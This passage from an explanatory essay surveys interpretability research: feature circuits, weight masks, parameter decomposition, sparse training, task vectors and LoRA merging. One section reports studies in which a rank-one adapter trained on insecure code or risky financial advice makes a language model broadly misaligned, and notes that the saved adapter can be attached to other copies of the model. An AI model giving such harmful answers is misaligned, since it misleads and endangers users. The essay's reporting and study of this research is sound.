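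### Circuits made of features

An attention head can carry many features in superposition, so researchers have also looked for circuits made of smaller pieces. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used *sparse autoencoders*, which are separate networks trained to describe a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + ε

Here x is the list of activations, vᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present, b is a constant and ε is whatever the description leaves out. Most of the fᵢ are zero for any one input.

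The next step is to find the features that matter for a particular behaviour. Let m measure how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". The effect of changing a feature from its value f in one sentence to its value f′ in another is approximately

(∂m/∂f) × (f′ − f)

which researchers can calculate for all the features at once. Marks and colleagues kept the features with the largest average effects, and worked out the connections between them in a similar way.

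In Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's ability to match verbs to their subjects, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 features and 50,000 neurons. The comparison favors the features, because their circuits could also include the leftover term ε, and removing it from the residual stream severely disrupted the models. Even so, removing just a few features destroyed the ability, while hundreds or thousands of neurons had to be removed to have the same effect.

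The circuits also overlapped. Both models handled "the dogs that the man feeds" much like "the dogs near the gate". They detected whether the subject was singular or plural, carried that information past the intervening words, and then selected the verb form. These circuits overlapped less with those for simpler sentences.

These boundaries are in the model's activations, though, and two features that are easy to separate there may still depend on many of the same weights. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) removed the connections in image classifiers that mattered least to a chosen feature and checked whether the feature still responded to the same images. Only some features survived the removal of nearly all the connections leading to them. Some features therefore have compact circuits, but researchers can't assume that every feature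 does.

Another method, *circuit tracing*, maps how features influence one another while a model answers a single prompt. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used it in 2025 to study how a Claude model adds 36 and 59. They found that the model used shortcuts, combining a rough estimate of the total with a separate calculation of the last digit. The model also reused some of this addition circuitry in very different contexts.

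### Networks that learn the same thing twice

Older experiments suggest that networks often fail to reuse what they have learned. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for parts in a trained network by freezing its weights and training a *weight mask*, a set of on/off switches, one for each weight. They trained the mask to preserve one chosen function, with a penalty for each weight left on. The weights that remained were the part of the network responsible for that function.

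One network learned to add and to multiply, using the same input and output neurons for both. The two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, so the network had developed specialised parts.

Another network received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output a + b and c + d. It learned a separate adder for each sum, although one adder could have done both. When Csordás and colleagues removed all the weights needed for a + b from a simple network, its accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to 20%, while its accuracy on c + d was still 94%. In a recurrent network, which processes its input in repeated steps, the separation was almost perfect, with accuracies of 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d.

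They found the same lack of reuse when a network learned to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been shuffled differently for each task. The network learned most of its later layers again for each new task until it ran out of unused weights, even though a new first layer could have undone the shuffle and passed the result to the existing later layers.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because of routing. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring different inputs to it in the same format and send the results to different places, which is hard for ordinary layers to learn. Attention heads may make this easier because they can copy information from any position in a text. This could help explain why GPT-2 reused heads while the simpler networks learned two adders. It can't be the whole explanation, because a transformer that Csordás and colleagues studied also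 needed separate weights for certain combinations of simple commands, even though the same rules applied to all of them.

In *Break It Down* (2023), Michael Lepori, Thomas Serre and Ellie Pavlick reached a more favourable conclusion about boundaries. They gave image and language models tasks that combined two simpler ones, and used a similar masking method to look for a subnetwork for each subtask. They could often remove one subtask's subnetwork and leave performance on the other largely intact. This supports the idea that networks have specialised parts, but doesn't show that they reuse them.

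### Two skulls with different insides

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce poorly organised networks even when their outputs are perfect. Their evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its coordinates. Users chose the pictures they liked, and the program made altered versions of the networks behind them.

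One line of breeding led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull by gradient descent. The two pictures looked identical. Each network's input is a position in the picture, so the researchers could also display every neuron's activity as a picture. Most neurons in the bred network showed symmetrical patterns from the early layers onwards, and some corresponded to the eyes, nose or mouth. Those in the trained network showed irregular patches, and the left and right halves did not match until the last layer.

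Changing single weights revealed the same difference. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In the trained network, such changes distorted the whole picture. Two networks can therefore produce identical outputs and still respond differently to internal changes. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates this point in terms of causal models.

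Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured* and *entangled*. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do what one could do. For example, different circuits produce the two halves of the skull. It is entangled because changing one mechanism also alters others that should be independent. Entanglement supports the objection that the parts of a network have no boundaries. Fracture is a different problem, much the same as the lack of reuse that Csordás and colleagues found.

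The trained network remained disorganised when Kumar and colleagues looked along other directions in the activations and when they changed the weights in random directions. They ran these checks because examining one neuron at a time can hide the boundaries between features, and so might make an organised network look disorganised.

The evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three trials but failed three times with chickens, ducks and geese. It might have had separate circuits for the two cases, or one unreliable circuit that the prompts affected differently. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but the outputs alone can't show whether its circuits had merged.

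### Can gradient descent produce cleaner parts?

Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning affects whether a network becomes fractured, because the skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls. They don't claim that gradient descent always produces fractured networks, and later work supports the view that the result depends on training conditions.

In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the same Picbreeder images and repeatedly removed neurons whose activity closely resembled that of others. In one case this left 343 of 5,477 weights, and the remaining neurons showed clearer, more symmetrical patterns. The researchers measured the improvement by changing one weight at a time and using an image-recognition model to check whether the picture still showed the same object.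 Their method scored above zero on this test, while three standard methods of removing weights scored zero. Their method worked best at a particular number of layers for each picture, and adding or removing a few layers lowered the score sharply.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, changed the training objective instead. A second network compresses the first network's activations, and the new objective penalizes the first network when they are hard to compress. With this penalty, a network trained to draw a butterfly developed more regular features, and a small transformer learned division modulo 97 about 12 times faster than with weight decay alone. Two of Kumar's co-authors, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, also worked on this paper.

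Separate parts sometimes appear without training designed to produce them. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that five hidden processes jointly produced. A transformer could track every combination of the processes' states, which takes 242 dimensions, or track each process separately, which takes ten. Nothing in the data indicated that there were five processes, but the activations settled into about ten dimensions, with each process in its own set of dimensions perpendicular to the others. When the processes were not fully independent, the transformers still began with the separate representation and later added dimensions to capture the dependence.

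Shai and colleagues studied how a network represents the state of the world, while Kumar and colleagues mainly studied the mechanisms that compute an output. A network could represent five processes separately in its activations and still learn the same operation five times. But together, the experiments are evidence against the claim that gradient descent always entangles everything.

### Reuse is not copying

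A reused head is a single set of weights used in many tasks. When GPT-2 uses a mover head for both names and colours, it uses the same weights for both rather than a separate copy for each. The model runs the head at every position in a text, perhaps thousands of times, with the same weights each time. If training changes those weights, every later run changes too, so the runs can't diverge and compete as the descendants of a gene can.

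The two adders in the experiment by Csordás and colleagues come closer to a population, since there are two of them and training can change one without changing the other. But neither adder came from the other, so by Godfrey-Smith's definition neither is a copy. They are alike because the network learned addition twice from similar examples.

The mover heads in a large model could also compete with one another, because they do the same kind of work with separate weights, and a task can rely on one more than another. But nothing in these studies suggests that one mover head gave rise to the others.

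A reused head, like Eurisko's rule H59, can gain influence without being copied. The head does so by being used for more tasks. A head that works well for names might also prove useful for colours, then for capitals, and become more important to the network each time. Whether that would make it a successful competitor depends on how the additional tasks affect it.

### What more tasks do to a part

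In a simple model, n tasks share a part with one adjustable setting, h. Task i works best when h equals hᵢ and adds ½k(h − hᵢ)² to the loss, where k measures how much errors in the setting matter. Training then brings h to the average of the hᵢ, so if one task's best setting moves by 1, h moves by only 1/n. With one task, h moves by the full 1, and with 20 tasks it moves by 0.05.

If something other than the loss pushes h with a constant force g, the setting moves by g/(nk), so this push also has a twentieth of the effect on a part with 20 users that it has on a part with one. The same tasks that protect the part from disruption also keep it from drifting far towards settings that might help it spread while harming the network.

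More users also help a part to survive weight decay. Suppose that all the tasks work best at h = 1 and that weight decay adds a penalty of ½λh². Training then settles at

h = nk/(nk + λ)

If k and λ are equal, a part used by one task ends up at half its ideal strength, and a part used by nine tasks ends up at 0.9 of it. If the network instead learned the function separately for each of the nine tasks, the penalty would apply nine times.

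This protection works only while the training data include the other tasks. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested what happens when they don't. They built a network by hand to compute the absolute value of x (x without its minus sign), with a shared part for positive and negative numbers, and compared it with networks that had learned the same function by gradient descent. They then trained all the networks on positive numbers only, first to lower the function's slope from 1 to 0.25 and then to restore it. They repeated this cycle 20 times.

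The hand-built network remained much more accurate on negative numbers. A change to the shared part affects both sides equally, so when training restored the slope for positive numbers, it largely restored it for negative ones too. This required the target to change gradually, because a large change can alter the weights that serve only positive numbers and break the symmetry. The hand-built network also lost its advantage when the new target was a sawtooth pattern that did not fit its structure.

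Experiments with the Picbreeder skull gave similar results. Lehman and Stanley trained the networks only on the area around the mouth, as the target mouth gradually opened and closed 30 times. The rest of the face stayed intact in the bred network but deteriorated in the gradient-trained one. When the new target was an X painted across one side of the skull, both networks' images deteriorated badly. If training no longer checks the other uses of a shared part, changes to that part can therefore harm those uses as readily as improve them.

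A reused part can also persist in a task where it does slight harm. In GPT-2 Medium, the inhibition heads worked slightly against the correct answer in the colour task. Replacing their output with output from another prompt improved the model's preference for the correct colour by about 1% to 3%. These heads are important for completing sentences with names, and questions about lists of coloured objects are presumably rare in the training data. Training therefore favoured keeping the heads and put little pressure on their effect on colours. A pleiotropic gene can persist in the same way when its main effect is useful and a side effect is mildly harmful.

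A widely used part could have a more serious side effect if the effect appeared only in situations that training seldom covers. The part would persist because of its useful work, and the harmful effect would persist with it. This would still not be selection for the harmful effect, because the effect does not help the part gain tasks or strength.

Selection of the kind Christiano described requires influential heads to keep gaining influence at the expense of others, partly because of the influence they already have. Merullo and colleagues examined finished models, so their results can't show whether this happens. To find out, researchers would have to follow individual heads through training and check whether those that serve more tasks early on acquire more new tasks than equally capable heads that started with fewer.

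## Splitting a network's weights into parts: pruning, decomposition and sparse training

Most of what a network learns isn't contained in a separate component such as an attention head, and the standard objection is strongest there. The overlap calculation suggested a possible answer, because circuits that share every weight can still have their own directions in the space of possible weights. To find out whether trained networks contain such circuits, researchers have to look for directions in that space rather than groups of individual weights.

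### Winning tickets

The simplest way to look for parts is *pruning*, or removing weights from a trained network. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin trained image classifiers, removed the weights that ended up smallest, reset the others to their original random values and trained again. The reduced networks often had less than a fifth of the weights but learned the task at least as fast as the full networks and about as accurately. The same reduced networks did worse when they started from new random values. Frankle and Carbin compared a large network to a batch of lottery tickets, where each ticket is a smaller network within it and the few winners are those that happen to have good starting values.

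A lucky start did help some of the circles in modular addition survive, but a winning ticket is a subset of weights that researchers pick out after training, despite the contest its name suggests. The original network doesn't inherit the ticket or pass it on; researchers carry it into a second round of training. A ticket also performs the whole task, so it contains every circuit the task needs and doesn't show whether one circuit could gain at another's expense.

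### Skills that pruning cannot separate

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried to use pruning to keep one skill and delete another. Their networks received strings of bits in which some bits indicated which others to examine, and had to decide whether those contained an odd or even number of ones. The networks learned to do this for six groups of three bits, and for two larger groups that combined the first three groups and the last three.

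Michaud and colleagues then removed the neurons that mattered least for the first combination and retrained the network briefly on that combination alone. Even when they removed as many neurons as they could without losing the first skill, a little retraining often brought back some of the second skill. The result varied with the random starting weights, and in some networks pruning removed the second skill permanently.

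They had more success when they continued training on the first combination with a penalty on the size of each neuron's weights. They could then remove more neurons, and the second skill did not come back. This is weaker evidence of a boundary than it seems, because the extra training did not reward the second skill and the penalty favored shrinking whatever weights supported it.

In the same study, Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about a billion weights, aiming to keep only its ability to predict Python code. After some further training on Python, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those rated least important for Python. If the model has a set of "Python neurons", this rating did not identify it. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that their pruning method was simple and that a better one might separate skills more cleanly.

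Skills can also depend on each other for reasons other than shared storage. In another experiment, the combined task covered 16 bits in four groups. Twenty-seven of 40 networks learned the combination when the training data also included the single groups, but none of 40 did when the data contained only the combination, even after two billion examples. The network probably builds the combined skill from the simpler ones, so it cannot start learning the combination until they exist.

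These tests are good evidence that skills rarely have their own neurons, but removing neurons can't reveal circuits that share the same neurons and are separate only as directions.

### Directions in weight space

A network's weights form a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a single point in a space with one dimension per weight. Suppose a network has just two weights, 0.8 and 0.2. Then

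(0.8, 0.2) = 0.5 × (1, 1) + 0.3 × (1, −1)

Circuits along (1, 1) and (1, −1) can change separately, like the two features that shared two neurons. For example, training can raise the first circuit's strength from 0.5 to 0.6 and leave the second's at 0.3 by moving the weights from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.9, 0.3).

But the vector (0.8, 0.2) is also 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 1), and infinitely many other pairs of directions can be scaled to add up to it. The sum alone doesn't determine which pair corresponds to the network's circuits. *Parameter decomposition* methods try to find that pair by checking which parts the network needs for which inputs.

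Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements for a good decomposition:

1. **Faithfulness.** The parts add up to the network's actual weights.
2. **Minimality.** On any one input, a few parts are enough to reproduce the network's output.
3. **Simplicity.** Each part does as little as possible.

They give the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. It may store this fact across many neurons in several layers, but they argue that a single direction in weight space still holds it. Removing the weights' component along that direction should change the network's outputs about the sky but not unrelated ones.

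The measure of simplicity is *rank*. A matrix of rank one has the form uvᵀ, like each circuit in the overlap calculation, and matrices of higher rank are sums of several such terms.

Attribution-based parameter decomposition starts with a list of candidate parts and improves them by training. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output. It then runs the network with only the parts that have the largest estimated effects and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's. One penalty keeps the sum of all the parts close to the original weights, and another keeps each part's rank low.

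### Tests on networks with known parts

The first test used the toy model of superposition, with five features in two dimensions and with 40 features in ten. A standard matrix factorisation can't find more parts than there are dimensions, but this method found one for every feature. The parts pointed in almost exactly the right directions, though they were up to 11% too small. The boundaries between parts were fairly easy to find, because each feature in that model has its own column of weights.

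A harder test used a network that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons, one function for each input feature. Each feature entered the layer as a random direction in 1,000 dimensions, so every weight in the layer's input matrix served all 100 features. Braun and colleagues still recovered a part for each function, and each part used the same neurons that the original network used for that function. In at least one trained network, then, circuits can share every weight in a matrix and still have their own directions. Recovering the parts was easier because 100 random directions in 1,000 dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

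Some parts wrongly included a piece of a second function, more often when the 50 neurons were divided between two layers. The method also took a lot of computation, because each part could be as large as the whole network. It worked only with carefully chosen settings, including the number of parts to keep for each input, which nobody would know in advance for a real model.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced that setting with a test of whether the network needs each part. Their method splits every weight matrix into rank-one pieces, and a small trained function predicts each piece's importance, g, for the current input. The method then multiplies the piece by

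m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with an importance of 1 stays whole, and a piece with an importance of 0 can shrink by any amount. Training requires the output to stay the same for all the random choices, while a penalty pushes the importances towards zero. Suppose two pieces cancel each other out. Removing both changes nothing, but removing one changes the output, so the method has to count both as important.

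This version recovered the features of the toy model with almost no error in direction or size. It also worked on networks where the earlier method had failed, including one with three layers of neurons.

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, split up gradients instead of weights. They calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the difference between the network's outputs on two inputs. They then looked for a set of directions in weight space such that combining a few of them would approximately rebuild the gradient for any input.

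One test network had to produce ten different mixtures of ten inputs, so the circuits for different inputs had to share weights. The method found ten directions, one per input, and rebuilt the gradients with an error of 6.4%. In a deeper network that squared each of five numbers, the method found the five circuits, but the error was 32%, partly because the settings allowed too few directions per input. In one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories, the error was 40%, but many of the block's 100 directions had recognisable roles, such as predicting "you" after "Thank".

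Chrisman and colleagues also moved the weights along one direction at a time. In the squaring network, even fairly large moves changed mainly the output that the direction served. The circuits could therefore change separately if a researcher chose the direction.

In training, the gradients set the direction in which the weights change, but the same results suggest that training could do something similar. A training step adds up gradients from many inputs. If the gradient for each input is a combination of a few directions, the whole step is a combination of those directions too, and each circuit is strengthened or weakened mainly by the inputs that use it. This inference is reasonable for the toy networks but shaky for the language model, where the directions left much of the gradient unexplained.

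### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed an entire small language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Their method shrinks unimportant pieces at random, searches for the combinations of changes that do the most damage, and trains the pieces to withstand both.

They split 24 weight matrices into rank-one pieces, and the model used about 10,000 of them. At any one position in a text, it needed about 205, or 2%. The matrices contain about 28 million weights, more than enough for 10,000 pieces to vary independently.

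Many pieces had a narrow role. One responded to the word "it", and several responded to the first character of an emoticon. The pieces in the attention layers usually spanned several heads. For example, one head in the second layer attended mostly to the previous word, and other heads in the layer did so less. A single pair of pieces, one for queries and one for keys, produced most of this behaviour in all these heads.

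Researchers can also use the pieces to make some selective changes to a model's behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues altered the output direction of one emoticon piece so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces, :o, with limited effects on other text. They had picked this case because it looked easy, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) isolated only the pieces that process chosen inputs and left the rest of the network in one large remainder. In a transformer with 12 blocks, they deleted or rewired particular memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs.

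However, the pieces don't fully account for the model. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran it with only the pieces their method rated important for each input, it predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The decomposition held up moderately well when they searched for damaging combinations for 20 steps, but after 160 steps they had found sets of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal wrecked the output.

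They would not want a decomposition to withstand every such attack, because a thorough search can add up tiny amounts of interference from many inactive circuits in a combination that would almost never arise by itself. They don't know how much robustness is enough. For a circuit in training, that depends on whether ordinary updates ever push many small overlaps in the same direction, as the search is designed to do.

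### Does the method find the parts or create them?

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) makes the usual argument that if gradient descent encodes mechanisms in a network's weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. But a method that rewards small, rarely used parts will produce such parts from almost any network, whether or not training acted on them separately. Applying the replicator equation to groups of weights chosen beforehand has the same weakness.

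The network with 50 neurons and 100 functions shows that this can happen. Two methods from the same researchers gave different results on this kind of network. The attribution-based method split the layer's output matrix into about 100 parts, roughly one per function, while the stochastic method found a single part of rank 50, which the network used for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that the 100 parts came from a badly chosen setting. Their stochastic method could also split the matrix into about 100 parts if they made the penalty on importance too strong.

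Sometimes the weights alone don't contain enough information to settle the matter. Suppose eight circuits respond to different input directions, v₁ to v₈, but all produce the same output direction, u. Their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ + … + uv₈ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂ + … + v₈)ᵀ

which is itself a matrix of rank one. By the measure of rank, the eight circuits together are as simple as any one of them. What distinguishes them is that different inputs use them, and the 2026 method therefore adds a penalty for pieces that the network uses often. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by describing each piece with an input direction, an output direction and a condition for when it takes part. A separate function estimates that condition, so the boundary depends partly on the data and on the researchers' tools.

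The evidence from the language model is mixed. When Bushnaq and colleagues gave their method between half and four times the usual number of pieces, it always used 6,500 to 7,000 of them (counted slightly differently from the figure above). Comparable methods that decompose activations kept finding more features as their capacity grew. The total should stay stable if the network itself limits the number of parts.

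But when Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed the same model again from different random starting points, they often got different pieces. On average, a piece's closest match in another run had a similarity of only 0.28, where 1 means identical. That is well above the 0.01 for untrained pieces, so the results of the runs were partly similar. The pieces from different runs may cover the same region of weight space for a group of circuits but divide it differently. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions.

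This is a more serious problem for units of selection than for interpretability. Two different decompositions can both help a researcher predict what a model will do. But whether one part grew at another's expense depends on which parts we count, and two equally good decompositions could give different answers.

### Training with few weights

Another approach is to limit the number of nonzero weights during training so that the boundaries between parts are obvious. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which most weights had to be zero. They then removed as much of each model as they could while preserving its performance on a simple task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the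 task collapsed, so the rest of the model contained no equally good substitute.

At a given size, a model with fewer nonzero weights predicts text less well. To match an ordinary model, a sparse one has to be larger and takes far more computation to train. Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models jointly with existing ordinary ones, using simple maps to translate between their activations. This could help researchers understand an ordinary model, but it doesn't divide that model's own weights into clearer parts.

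*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights. In sparse models, a substantial share of the nonzero weights had roles that could be explained individually, unlike in ordinary models.

These models are counterexamples to the claim that all networks spread what they learn over overlapping weights. They are weaker evidence about ordinary networks, because researchers imposed the sparsity. The clearer boundaries between their circuits make a harmful circuit easier to find and remove, but also make it easier for training to strengthen one circuit without strengthening the others.

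### Following a part through training

To tell whether a network's parts were units of selection during training, researchers would need to know whether each part's strength changed independently, which a decomposition of the finished network can't show. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a first step, which they have not yet tried. Since each part is a direction in weight space, researchers could express every training step as a combination of strengthening, weakening or altering existing parts and creating new ones.

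It would not be enough to show that a piece grew. Training starts from random weights, so almost any part of the finished weights, however arbitrary, will seem to grow from nearly nothing. The useful evidence is in the timing. Suppose a network learns circuit A at step 1,000 and circuit B at step 5,000, and that the two have perpendicular directions and the same final strength, 1. Now suppose a method wrongly splits the weights into C = (A + B)/√2 and D = (A − B)/√2. The strengths would be:

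| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Between the two steps | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| After step 5,000 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |

A and B each change once, at different times. C and D jump together at step 1,000, and then C doubles while D vanishes. Someone who trusted the wrong split might conclude that C had driven out D, although nothing had competed. If A and B had always risen together, nobody could have told the two splits apart from a record of training, but then there would be little reason to call A and B separate units.

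Real circuits may also change direction as they grow, so a fixed direction taken from the end of training could miss their earlier forms. Researchers could decompose the network at several stages of training and match the pieces from one stage to the next. However, repeated decompositions of the same weights already differ so much that real change would be hard to detect. Starting each decomposition from the pieces found at the previous stage might help.

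The most convincing test would be to intervene, as Ding and colleagues did with the circles in modular addition. Researchers could strengthen one piece partway through training, continue training as usual, and check whether it was still stronger than competing pieces thousands of steps later. They would have to compare it with arbitrary directions of the same size, since any change to the weights may have some lasting effect. Ding and colleagues knew their candidates before training from the mathematics of the task. For a language model, the candidates would have to come from a decomposition, so the result would be evidence about both the decomposition and the piece.

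## Task vectors and adapters: learned parts that are copied between models

Researchers can sometimes isolate a learned part without searching a finished network for it. When they *fine-tune* a model, which means training it further on a narrower task, they can save the changes to its weights as a separate file and add them to other models. This copies learned parts between models, which ordinary training doesn't do.

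### Adding one model's training to another

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, called the recorded change a *task vector*:

τ = θ′ − θ

A task vector is the difference τ = θ′ − θ, where θ is a model's weights before fine-tuning and θ′ is its weights afterwards. To give the skill learned in fine-tuning to another model with weights φ, one computes φ + λτ, where λ sets the strength of the addition.

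Suppose a model has two weights, 0.80 and 0.20, and fine-tuning on medical text moves them to 0.83 and 0.15. The task vector is the change, (0.03, −0.05). Somebody else fine-tunes the same starting model on legal text and gets 0.78 and 0.24. Adding the medical vector to the legal model at full strength gives 0.81 and 0.19, and the resulting model should handle both kinds of text.

Ilharco and colleagues tested this on CLIP, a family of image models, with eight tasks such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs. With two task vectors added, the original model kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. With all eight added, the best result was 91.2%. The vectors for different tasks were nearly perpendicular, which probably explains why they interfered so little with each other.

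Subtracting a task vector can also reduce a behavior. Fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments raised the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 57%. When the researchers subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model, the share fell to 0.8%, and the model still predicted ordinary text almost as well as before. Adding a random vector of the same size made no difference, so the effect depended on the direction of the change.

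### How small a portable part can be

A task vector is as long as the model's whole list of weights. A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, is much smaller. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula for one weight matrix:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The original matrix W₀ stays fixed, and training adjusts only B, which has r columns, and A, which has r rows. The rank r is small, and α/r is a fixed scale. B starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Adding a trained adapter to W₀ produces an ordinary model whose difference from the original is a task vector.

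If r is 1, B is a single column and A is a single row, so the adapter has the same form, uvᵀ, as each circuit in the overlap calculation. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, the adapter contains 8,000 numbers and can change all 16 million weights. Although the learned change is spread over the whole matrix, anyone with the file can add or remove it exactly.

*Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that a rank-one adapter recovered 73% to 90% of the reasoning performance of full fine-tuning, with about 0.03% as many trained numbers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 numbers in a language model with 7.6 billion weights. They used reinforcement learning (training by reward), and the model's score on school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. Their results also include a starting score of 88% from an earlier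 study, which would make the gain much smaller. But averaged over six maths tests, training the 13 numbers gave about two-thirds of the improvement from training every weight.

The adapter's thirteen numbers adjust the strength of fixed patterns, which Morris and colleagues built from the model's own weights and some random matrices. Thirteen numbers can't contain a method for solving maths problems, so most of the ability must already have been in the model, and the adapter made the model use it more.

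### Broad misalignment in a rank-one adapter

A harmful trait can also fit into a small adapter. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues found that training a language model to write insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) states that Edward Turner and colleagues then produced the effect with a single rank-one adapter and reported a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour during training.

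Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which has about 14 billion weights. They trained a rank-one adapter on risky financial advice, asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and had another model judge the answers. The adapter caused broad misalignment, but the researchers found no internal transition that reliably coincided with it.

The trait was also sensitive to further training. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed enough to remove it, and training on bad advice did not bring it back. Then Rao and colleagues noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. After they matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. They conclude that earlier studies may have overestimated how robust the effect is.

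This is evidence that a broad behavioural trait can be a small unit, but the adapter may switch on something that the original model already contained. Rao and colleagues cite work by Miles Wang and colleagues, who found that features for misaligned "personas" controlled the effect. Similarly, a mutation in a single gene can make a fruit fly grow legs where its antennae should be, because the rest of its genome already contains what it needs to build a leg.

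The trait's fragility in training matters less once somebody has saved the adapter. Training one copy of the model further does not change the saved file, and anyone can attach that file to another copy.

### When copied parts interfere

Task vectors from different models often change the same weight in different directions. In *TIES-Merging*, Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023) identified two ways this weakens the merged model. A change that matters to one task can shrink when it is averaged with unimportant changes from the other models, and changes with opposite signs can cancel.

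Their method has three steps:

1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep the largest 20% of the changes and set the others to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes and use the sign of the total.
3. **Merge.** Average only the changes that have that sign.

Suppose three models changed a weight by +0.6, −0.4 and +0.02. A plain average is about +0.07. If trimming removes the +0.02, the other two add up to +0.2, so the elected sign is positive. The method then discards the −0.4, which leaves a merged change of +0.6.

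With fixed settings, this approach averaged 86.0% accuracy on the larger of two image models, compared with 79.6% for plain averaging and 83.3% for adding task vectors. Separate models, each fine-tuned for one task, averaged 94.2%. But on T5-base, a small language model, the approach scored 69.7%, lower than the 73.2% from simply adding the vectors.

Later tests on larger language models were less encouraging. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025) merged up to 12 published, fine-tuned versions of each of four models with 3 to 8 billion weights. Only adding task vectors reliably gave a noticeable improvement, and with all 12 versions the average gain over the original model was about one percentage point. TIES gained 0.1 points. Two newer methods, which reshape the combined change to reduce interference or balance its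 directions, lost 2.4 and 5.4 points.

The task vectors in that study came from unrelated projects, and only a quarter of the fine-tuned versions beat their original model on the average of 16 tests. The failures therefore leave open whether useful skills can be combined, but they show that a part that works in the model where it developed may be useless or harmful in another.

### Why the models need a common ancestor

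All the models in Ilharco and colleagues' experiments started from the same trained network. When models start from different networks, weights at the same position may have unrelated functions. For example, neuron 1 might respond to wheels and neuron 2 to windows in one network, and the other way round in a second network. The two networks can compute the same function, but averaging their weights produces two neurons that each respond to a mixture of wheels and windows.

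This problem arises because reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change the network's output. A layer of ten neurons has more than 3.6 million possible orders. Models that share an ancestor usually avoid the problem because fine-tuning tends to keep each neuron in roughly the same role. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which networks trained separately from the same partly trained starting point could be averaged without a large rise in loss.

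Researchers have tried to match the neurons of unrelated networks before combining them. According to *BUMP* (2026), one early method, Git Re-Basin, worked only with certain designs and with networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual, and the first success with transformers came in 2025. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues, 2025) reorders a task vector to fit a newly trained transformer. The method first matches whole attention heads, then the units inside each pair of heads, so that weights from different heads don't get mixed.

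In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Watanabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) showed how specific an adapter can be to its original model. They took seven image models with the same architecture but different training data, and trained a separate adapter on each for the same task. They then added the seven adapters together and attached the sum to each model. Across eight tasks, average accuracy rose from 59.9% to 90.1%, almost the same as with each model's own adapter alone.

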